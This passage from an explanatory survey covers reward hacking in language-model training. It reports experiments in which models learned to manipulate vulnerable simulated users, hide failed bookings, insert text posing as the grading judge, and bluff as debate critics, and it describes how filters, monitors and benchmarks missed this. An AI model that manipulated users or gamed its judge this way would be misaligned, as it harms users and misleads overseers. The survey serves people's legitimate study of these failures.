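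In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a larger model, built with SpaceXAI and trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build in December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the five-hour loop, so it's unclear whether either model learned from users this way.

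## Experiments with simulated users who reward flattery

OpenAI and Cursor trained models on feedback from real users but published little about which users rewarded which behavior. With simulated users, researchers can decide in advance who rewards what and observe every step of the feedback loop. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to study what a safety-trained chatbot learns when some users give high ratings to answers that harm them.

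### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each round it talked with simulated users, and another language model, instructed to take the user's perspective, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The software labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. The remaining seven-eighths had no effect on training.

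The researchers trained the policy on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is similar to DPO but uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the loop repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 conversation openings, enough that none repeated within a run.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | What the policy learned |
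|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for doing so | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | A reply that doesn't mention the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
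| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement with that opinion | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model behaved well in almost every case, though it gave some bad replies in action advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behavior, which then grew more extreme. On the most harmful therapy topics, the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini rated harmful reached 100% for users who rewarded such replies. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of stealing medication to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

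### Targeting 2% of users

In these runs every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people with a problem would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. *Gameable* users give good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others prefer sound advice. Before each conversation the policy received notes about the user, as a chatbot with a memory would. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

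Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. One example uses two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When he was described in the notes as receptive to feedback, the policy praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When he was described as considering the chatbot infallible, the policy told him that his staff and family were weak and that his staff should fear him more.

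A calculation with invented ratings shows why training favors this. Suppose a gameable user rates a harmful reply 9 and a sound one 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. The average ratings are then

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

harmful replies for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

harmful replies for gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, which a developer could easily overlook, but it adds 5 points to every conversation with a gameable user. In their online post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers report that gameable users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. They suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. If so, large products are more exposed than small ones,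 because 2% of 100 million users is 2 million people.

Targeting also depends on how well the policy can tell the two groups apart. With the ratings above, a harmful reply gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the policy is more than 6/11 (about 55%) sure that the user is gameable. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made the groups harder to distinguish. When both groups opened with identical messages, the policy had to rely on what users wrote next and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

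In another variant, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes described users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. Deleting sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory may therefore give little protection, since the model can instead use any detail that correlates with a user's ratings.

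Paid raters are less exposed to targeting because a model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Carroll points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, that hiding information about users also has limits, because developers can't hide a weakness that everyone has, such as being unable to see what a tool returned.

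### The routes in the four settings

In the therapy-talk and politics settings, the user gives one rating to one reply. The user's standards don't change, and the rating overstates the reply's worth, so these settings test evaluator error. The booking setting also tests evaluator error, but there the error occurs because users who want an accurate answer lack the information to recognize a false one. Even a user with good judgment would be fooled.

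Action advice contains evaluator change. After the policy's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go through with the harmful action, and the software decides at random, using that estimate, whether the user does. A user who has acted reports a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation in that happier state. If a records whether the user acted, the conversation's score is the average

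R = ½ · [ r₁ + r₂(a) ]

Suppose a user rates a warning 6, holds back, and also rates the next reply 6, for an average score of 6. If the model encourages the user instead, the user rates that reply only 5, but then acts, enjoys it and rates the next reply 9, for an average score of 7. Training on these averages reinforces the encouragement, although the user rated it lower than the warning. The standard RLHF update would not reinforce it over the warning, because it ignores later ratings.

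Williams and colleagues call everything the policy learned "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's values, though they grant that the mathematics allows either description. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how long an effect lasts. In action advice, the first reply changes how the user rates the second, which is enough to give the policy an incentive to cause that change. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two turns. Their training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer conversations are safe.

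Selection also affects the training signal, because only conversations with extreme ratings enter training and simulated users may leave a conversation early, which ends their ratings. Williams and colleagues don't report that the policy learned to exploit either fact. The policy could not corrupt the stored ratings because it could only talk to users.

### Two mitigations and how they backfired

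The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They turned comparisons from two public datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, into good and bad examples. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

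A later experiment used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. One version followed a generic instruction to spot harm, one followed a list of principles, and one rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth kept the vetoed replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy began to deceive users in another way, by steering them away from booking. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a pass to an international film festival, the policy didn't mention the error. It said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first. A user with a false confirmation discovers the error on arriving without a ticket, but one who has lost interest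 in the festival may never learn of it. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the filter removes one behavior and leaves the incentive that produced it.

The filter failed in two ways. In booking and action advice, it missed subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that the user could not see the tool and that hiding an error was deceptive. In therapy talk and politics, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. The online post suggests that if users consistently rate slightly worse advice above slightly better advice, the model may extrapolate to much worse advice that was never rewarded. OLMo 3 likewise became more sycophantic by training on pairs that did not visibly reward sycophancy. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from the data is not enough,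 because the remaining preferences can still favor worse responses.

Discarding a vetoed reply also doesn't penalize the policy, just as discarding broken tool calls didn't penalize Composer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because using vetoed replies as negative examples didn't solve the problem either.

### Why standard tests missed the behavior

In the conference version of their paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report the trained models' scores on two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and one toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures whether a user's suggested answer changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether a model praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each sentence 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences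 with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

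On the tests, the model that targeted 2% of users looked slightly better than the original, and the one with added safety data looked much better. The tests contain no notes about the user, so nothing in them prompted the targeted behavior. In reply to a reader of their post, the researchers guessed that scores would be much worse if the test prompts included the gameable users' traits, but they had not yet tried this.

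Missing cues can't fully explain the failure. The model trained only on gameable users had no incentive to limit its behavior to a few people, yet its scores rose only modestly on two tests and not at all on the third. A model can agree that someone should skip their medication without becoming more likely to accept a wrong quiz answer. The harmful behavior did, however, spread to other situations where it would have been rewarded. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

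Developers can look for such behavior by inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. An AI judge was good at detecting the overt harm in therapy talk and politics but often missed the steering in booking and action advice. Outside testers usually can't run this check because they don't have the training conversations.

Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. The policy had learned without writing any reasoning, but the researchers later asked it to reason before replying. It sometimes stated that it was exploiting a user's dependence, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, it recommended a drug in 19 of 20 replies even though its notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss many of these cases,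 because the model justifies the advice as kind.

### How realistic the simulated users are

The simulation builds in much of what the policy then exploits. The model playing a gameable user was told, for example, that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The booking tool failed every time, and in action advice the harmful choice reliably led to a good experience. Real users rate few messages, whereas the simulation rated every reply and then selected the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The researchers used this method because the models playing users were very bad at giving occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

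Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They add that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important. If even a small minority of users rewards harmful advice, a model may learn to find them. Such users plausibly exist, since some people like validation, many rate an answer before its consequences appear, and a few may deliberately reward bad behavior.

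This reply addresses the objection about the average user, but it depends on the minority giving consistent ratings and on something in the conversation identifying them. Real people's ratings would be noisier than those of a model following one instruction, and it is unknown how much data a model would need to learn targeting from them. The sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025 doesn't settle whether models learn targeting from real users, because it was widespread and OpenAI reported no evidence of targeting.

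The researchers did not use real people because repeated deployment would be expensive and, in settings such as therapy, possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that training can mislead real raters, and argue that users should be easier to game than raters. But that evidence is weaker than they suggest because passages were missing from the experiment's question-answering runs. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the training caused the behavior.

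### When larger models become more harmful

Williams and colleagues studied few models, and only their therapy talk setting included users who disliked harmful replies. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of therapy talk, action advice and politics. Half the users in each setting were gameable. In therapy talk the notes still identified these users, but in the other two settings the model had to infer who they were from how they wrote, such as how strongly they sought validation. In this version of action advice the user rates a single reply without acting first, so all three settings test evaluator error.

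A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each reply from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation (HEX). In therapy talk and action advice this meant encouraging harmful behavior, and in politics it meant siding with the user's ideology. The researchers then calculated

HEX gap = average HEX with gameable users − average HEX with other users

The gap measures targeting, not harm in general, because a model that is equally harmful to everyone has a gap of zero. Each run's result was its largest smoothed gap during training, so a brief lapse can count as much as a lasting one. To check the judge, the three researchers rated 150 replies themselves. The judge's scores matched theirs almost as closely as theirs matched one another's, although it gave lower harm scores than they did for therapy talk and action advice.

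The table shows how the HEX gap correlates with model size and with scores on a sycophancy test given before training, across the 11 models. A higher test score means a less sycophantic model.

| Setting | Correlation with model size | Correlation with score on sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Politics | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk but more in politics and action advice. The politics result is fragile, since leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation with size to 0.12. The sycophancy test reliably predicted exploitation only in action advice, where the model has to work out what the user wants to hear. Most of the other safety tests predicted little in any setting.

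Models could earn high ratings while giving safe advice. In therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings with little harmful encouragement. Across all models' replies to gameable users in these conversations, asking questions was associated with higher ratings and using cautious stock phrases with lower ones.

To find out why size had opposite effects, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. They first told the model that it was a therapy chatbot, which alone removed the clear link between size and harm. Next they added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable, which moved the correlation slightly towards the therapy result, though the results varied a lot. Finally they gave both groups messages in the same style, so that only the notes distinguished them, and the correlation came close to the one in therapy talk.

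The researchers conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note about vulnerability, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle hints. The experiment supports this, but it used only first-time requests, so it did not test the effect of another difference between the two settings, which is that therapy users have an ongoing problem while action-advice users are considering something for the first time.

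### On-policy sampling as a safety buffer

On-policy training can reinforce only replies the model already produces. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this creates a *safety buffer*. If safety training has made harmful replies rare enough, later training has almost none to reward.

The experiments train the model with GRPO. The model writes five replies to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one harmful reply scores 9 and four sound ones score 4. The average is 5, so the harmful reply gets +4 and each sound one gets −1 (GRPO also rescales these numbers). If all five replies are sound, training can only reinforce sound replies.

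Each run used 600 prompts, half of them from gameable users, which makes 1,500 replies to those users. A model that writes a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts would produce about 1.5 of them in a run. If the rate were once in 100,000, the chance of seeing any in a run would be 1.5%. But if training used replies from another model that encourages harm one time in ten, about 150 harmful replies would enter the data, however rarely the trained model would write them itself.

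To test where the protection comes from, the researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, without prior chat and safety training. In therapy talk, both developed large HEX gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no gap. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of safety training, because the two kinds of model also differ in their training to follow instructions.

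Eshuijs and colleagues also say that off-policy training lacks this buffer. That follows from their argument, but they did not test it, because they trained every model with GRPO. On-policy training is also not enough by itself, since Williams and colleagues collected fresh conversations from the current policy in every round and their safety-trained model still became harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to how Williams and colleagues chose training examples. They took the highest-rated conversations from a large pool of prompts, so one unusual harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. GRPO compares replies to a single prompt and mostly reinforces what the model writes often. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has run both methods on the same models and users.

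Reducing a model's influence over its training data does not always make a protocol safer. A stored dataset removes this influence, but if it contains another model's harmful replies, training on it can teach the model behavior it would hardly ever have tried. On-policy training can reinforce only behavior the model produces, which can help a model keep its good habits. However, in the action advice and politics experiments, larger chat models became more exploitative under the same on-policy method.

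The protection can also fail during training. In therapy talk, the HEX gap of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model did not increase for the first half of the run, then rose sharply past those of the two smallest models in its family. Its gap before training was zero, the same as that of the larger Qwen1.5 models that stayed much safer, so checking its initial replies would not have revealed the difference.

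## A separate AI model as judge

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the AI models that rated replies were instructed to imitate users, some of whom wanted harmful advice. Developers more often ask an AI judge to grade quality. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), the policy writes an answer, a second language model judges it using grading instructions, and that judgment becomes the reward. This method needs no human raters and works for tasks that ordinary software can't check, such as summarizing a long document. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

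A separate judge can be frozen, like the reward models fitted to stored preferences, whereas a judge that shares the policy's weights changes with every update.

### What freezing the judge prevents

As with a frozen reward model, the scoring rule stays fixed during the run, and a policy that only writes text can't alter the stored scores. The policy can still find wrong answers that the judge accepts.

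An AI judge is also vulnerable because it reads its grading instructions and the answer as one stream of text. The policy can exploit this by addressing the judge in its answer, for instance by stating that someone has already verified the solution. If this leads the judge to a wrong verdict, it is evaluator error. It would be record corruption if the grading software recorded a verdict written by the policy as the judge's own.

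### Judges with and without an answer key

A reference-free judge sees the question and the policy's answer but not the correct solution. Unless it first works out its own answer, it can only assess whether the reasoning looks right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from grade-school arithmetic. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

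Giving the judge a source document makes such errors easier to catch. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), an AI model turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a list of weighted grading criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the question, while a frozen judge also saw the passage and criteria. The reward was the share of available points the judge awarded.

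The trained policy earned 71.7% of the points on new questions. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks that did not come from the documents. These gains are better evidence of real progress because they were measured without the judge's scores. Bhattarai and colleagues calculate that splitting a grade into criteria reduces random error. With ten equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the variance of the error is a tenth of that with one criterion. But errors common to all the criteria, such as scoring confident prose too highly, don't average out, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

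Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a command-line terminal, will return after an action. In one version of the reward, the judge saw the true output and chose whether the current policy or its starting version had predicted it more closely. Training progressed slowly. The reward was only 0 or 1, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently.

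### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Many of the tasks that most need an AI judge have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated this situation with math problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

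For each solution, the software asked the judge eight times whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The judge saw the written solution but not the policy's private reasoning. To track how well the verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[ (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) ]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

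Suppose, in a made-up example, that 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts 66 of them, along with 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.68. Later in training, only 65 answers are right, and the judge accepts 62 of those and 28 of the 35 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.90, even though accuracy falls and the MCC drops to 0.24.

In the baseline run, reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% before declining. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, though its weights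 had not changed.

Learning to fool the judge also seems to transfer to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When the researchers rewarded verified answers, the policy received much higher rewards on its training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was smaller when the judge assigned the rewards. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question. If so, a few exploitable prompts could affect a model's behavior on many others.

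Two simple changes to the grading made the results worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Having the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

*Debate* uses the policy's own ability to find errors. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models by having them argue against each other before a judge. In Kenton and colleagues' version, a player called Alice writes a solution, another called Bob criticizes it, and the frozen judge reads both before voting. If Alice's share of the votes is r, Bob's reward is 1 − r. The same policy plays both roles with different instructions, and training improves it at both.

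Suppose that, without a critic, a persuasive wrong solution wins 7 of 8 votes and a plain correct one wins 6. Training then favors the wrong one, by 0.875 to 0.75. If Bob can point to the faulty step, the wrong solution might win only 2 votes, while the correct one, against a weaker objection, still wins 5. The correct solution now leads by 0.625 to 0.25. Bob also has a reason to find the mistake, since it raises his own reward from 0.125 to 0.75. (These vote counts are invented.)

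With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. Training on verified answers, which the researchers treat as an approximate ceiling, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The judge's MCC also remained stable for much longer than in the baseline, and Alice did not learn to pose as the judge.

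The gain of about 2 points is modest and comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with verified answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

According to the paper, it matters more that accuracy did not collapse. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that requires stopping at the right moment is of little use. But part of the stability might come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

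Debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary experiments, so the critic had to be trained too. Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions asked him to confirm correct solutions, and another asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. Under both, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. His reward depended only on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

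### How the critic exploited the judge

Adding a critic gives the judge a second source of misleading text. When Kenton and colleagues placed no limit on the length of critiques, Bob's grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. A critic that always wins also ruins the training signal for Alice, because her right and wrong solutions get nearly the same score, close to zero.

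The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. Results were similar at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

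Even with the limits, Bob did not always argue honestly. Bob found genuine gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob relied on bluffs, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. The judge often accepted these false claims.

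With this weaker judge, letting Alice reply improved both the judge's verdicts and her accuracy. Her accuracy was nearly as high as in debate without a reply under the stronger judge. But Alice used capital letters and accusations of her own in her replies, so the protocol improved her solutions without making her arguments honest. The extra turn brought no such improvement with the original judge, whose performance was already stable.

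Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less favorable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, its set-up was similar, with a weaker AI judge and mathematical problems, and the policy's solutions also became more accurate. But the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse over training. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems. The policy in that work, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them and judge most solutions, which left it little to learn about honest criticism. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two projects also used different models and training methods.

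The solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse because training responds to differences between scores. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still improve the policy if it rejects wrong ones even more often. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge, the verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy still rose to about the same peak. A developer who wants only good solutions might accept this, although the same model has also been learning to deceive its judge in the role of critic.

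Debate also needs a judge of some minimum ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate worked better than having one model argue its case alone only when the judge was above a capability threshold. They did not train the debaters, so the threshold may differ when debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses through training.

Kenton and colleagues found one reason why honest criticism is hard to teach. Bob learned to classify solutions himself when they rewarded him using the correct answers, and he did it well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

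### Judge quality and the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues describe exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested whether the judge's own quality matters more instead than the gap between judge and policy. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, using eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 12 policy-judge pairs. The judge saw the problem and the solution, and the reward depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

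To measure judge quality, Wang used the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The damage done by training was the *fooled fraction*:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training, and FPR is its rate later. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, h is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the policy has learned to get the judge to accept half of the errors it would have caught before training. The table shows six of the 12 pairs and two control runs that rewarded correct answers.

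| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
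| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | None (correct answers) | – | – | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | None (correct answers) | – | – | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points during training. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, the policy first learned some mathematics and then began to decline. Accuracy on the training problems rose in most of Wang's runs, which could have looked like progress. In the four pairs Wang checked, most of this rise occurred because the policy's random samples had become more like its single most likely answer, which was hardly more accurate than before.

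In control runs that used correct answers for the reward, the 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so it could have improved more than it did with the judges. The 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve with the judges isn't evidence against them. However, its collapse to 2% or 9% is evidence against them, because it stayed near 33% when the reward was correct.

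To compare the two explanations, Wang defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge has a gap of 1.49. If a larger advantage protected a judge, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. A second pair of runs, chosen in advance like the first, pointed the same way.

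Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC ended up less fooled (rank correlation −0.69). The gap's correlation with how fooled the judges ended up was −0.30, and its margin of error included zero. But 12 pairs were too few to show statistically that AUC was the better predictor.

These results don't refute Kenton and colleagues. In one experiment, weakening the judge sped up exploitation, but the policy stayed the same, so the judge's quality and its gap from the policy changed together, and either could explain the speedup. Wang's experiment varied the two separately, but almost entirely with judges at least as large as the policy, while Kenton and colleagues are concerned with policies that outgrow their judges. Wang's one smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was nearly equal to the policy, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. Results with this judge showed no sign of an effect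 from the gap, but the 1.5B judge used for comparison was already fooled almost completely, which left little room to detect one. The models were also tiny by current standards, and both experiments used only mathematics.

Wang's results suggest measuring how well a candidate judge separates the policy's right and wrong answers, because the judge's size is a poor guide to how often it will be fooled. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with fooled fractions between 0.37 and 0.85. AUC, which measures this separation, is also an imperfect guide. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B had nearly the same AUC with the 1.5B policy, but their final fooled fractions were 0.98 and 0.80.

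### Why training logs can't guarantee detection

Measuring a judge's quality requires some correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the logs from training can't replace them. The paper studies a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, accepts every correct one and also accepts some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is then

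p · (1 − q)

but its reward is p alone. If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward improves and accuracy falls from 48% to 42%.

Growth in q can cause further growth. Accepted errors contribute to the training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so, other things being equal, training favors them more strongly as they become more common. The opposite can happen if whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes them more likely than accepted errors.

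Suppose a verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The policy then receives the same rewards in both, and training produces the same logs. A monitor that relies only on those logs cannot tell the cases apart, however detailed the logs are. For the same reason, no correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of rejecting correct answers.

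A person who reads the answers brings outside knowledge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, anyone who looked at the baseline's solutions would have been suspicious of the comments written as if by the judge. But the fooled judges in Wang's study mostly accepted fluent wrong solutions, which a reader can catch only by checking the arithmetic. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers and using the results to adjust the training updates. In their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness that had occurred while the reward rose. The audits must be right, which is hard to ensure on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

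### Self-praise and penalized reasoning

Text aimed at the judge also appeared during training in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a large practical project. The policy was supposed to predict a computer's output, but it learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

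The Qwen Team made three changes. Software passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so praise in the policy's reasoning could not affect the score. The judge's instructions identified the parts of the output that had a single correct value, where added praise earned nothing. For some tasks, a program also checked the prediction and gave it a score of 0 or 25. The team combined the two scores, giving the program's 10% of the weight and the judge's, also out of 25, 90%.

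Praise can't affect the program check, but the check may be too weak on its own to remove the incentive to flatter the judge. If the ratio gives the weights in a single score, failing the check lowers that score by 2.5 points. Praise that raised the judge's score by 5 would add 4.5, so the policy would still gain from it. Restricting what the judge reads and where praise can earn credit therefore probably matters more on tasks where the check and the judge conflict.

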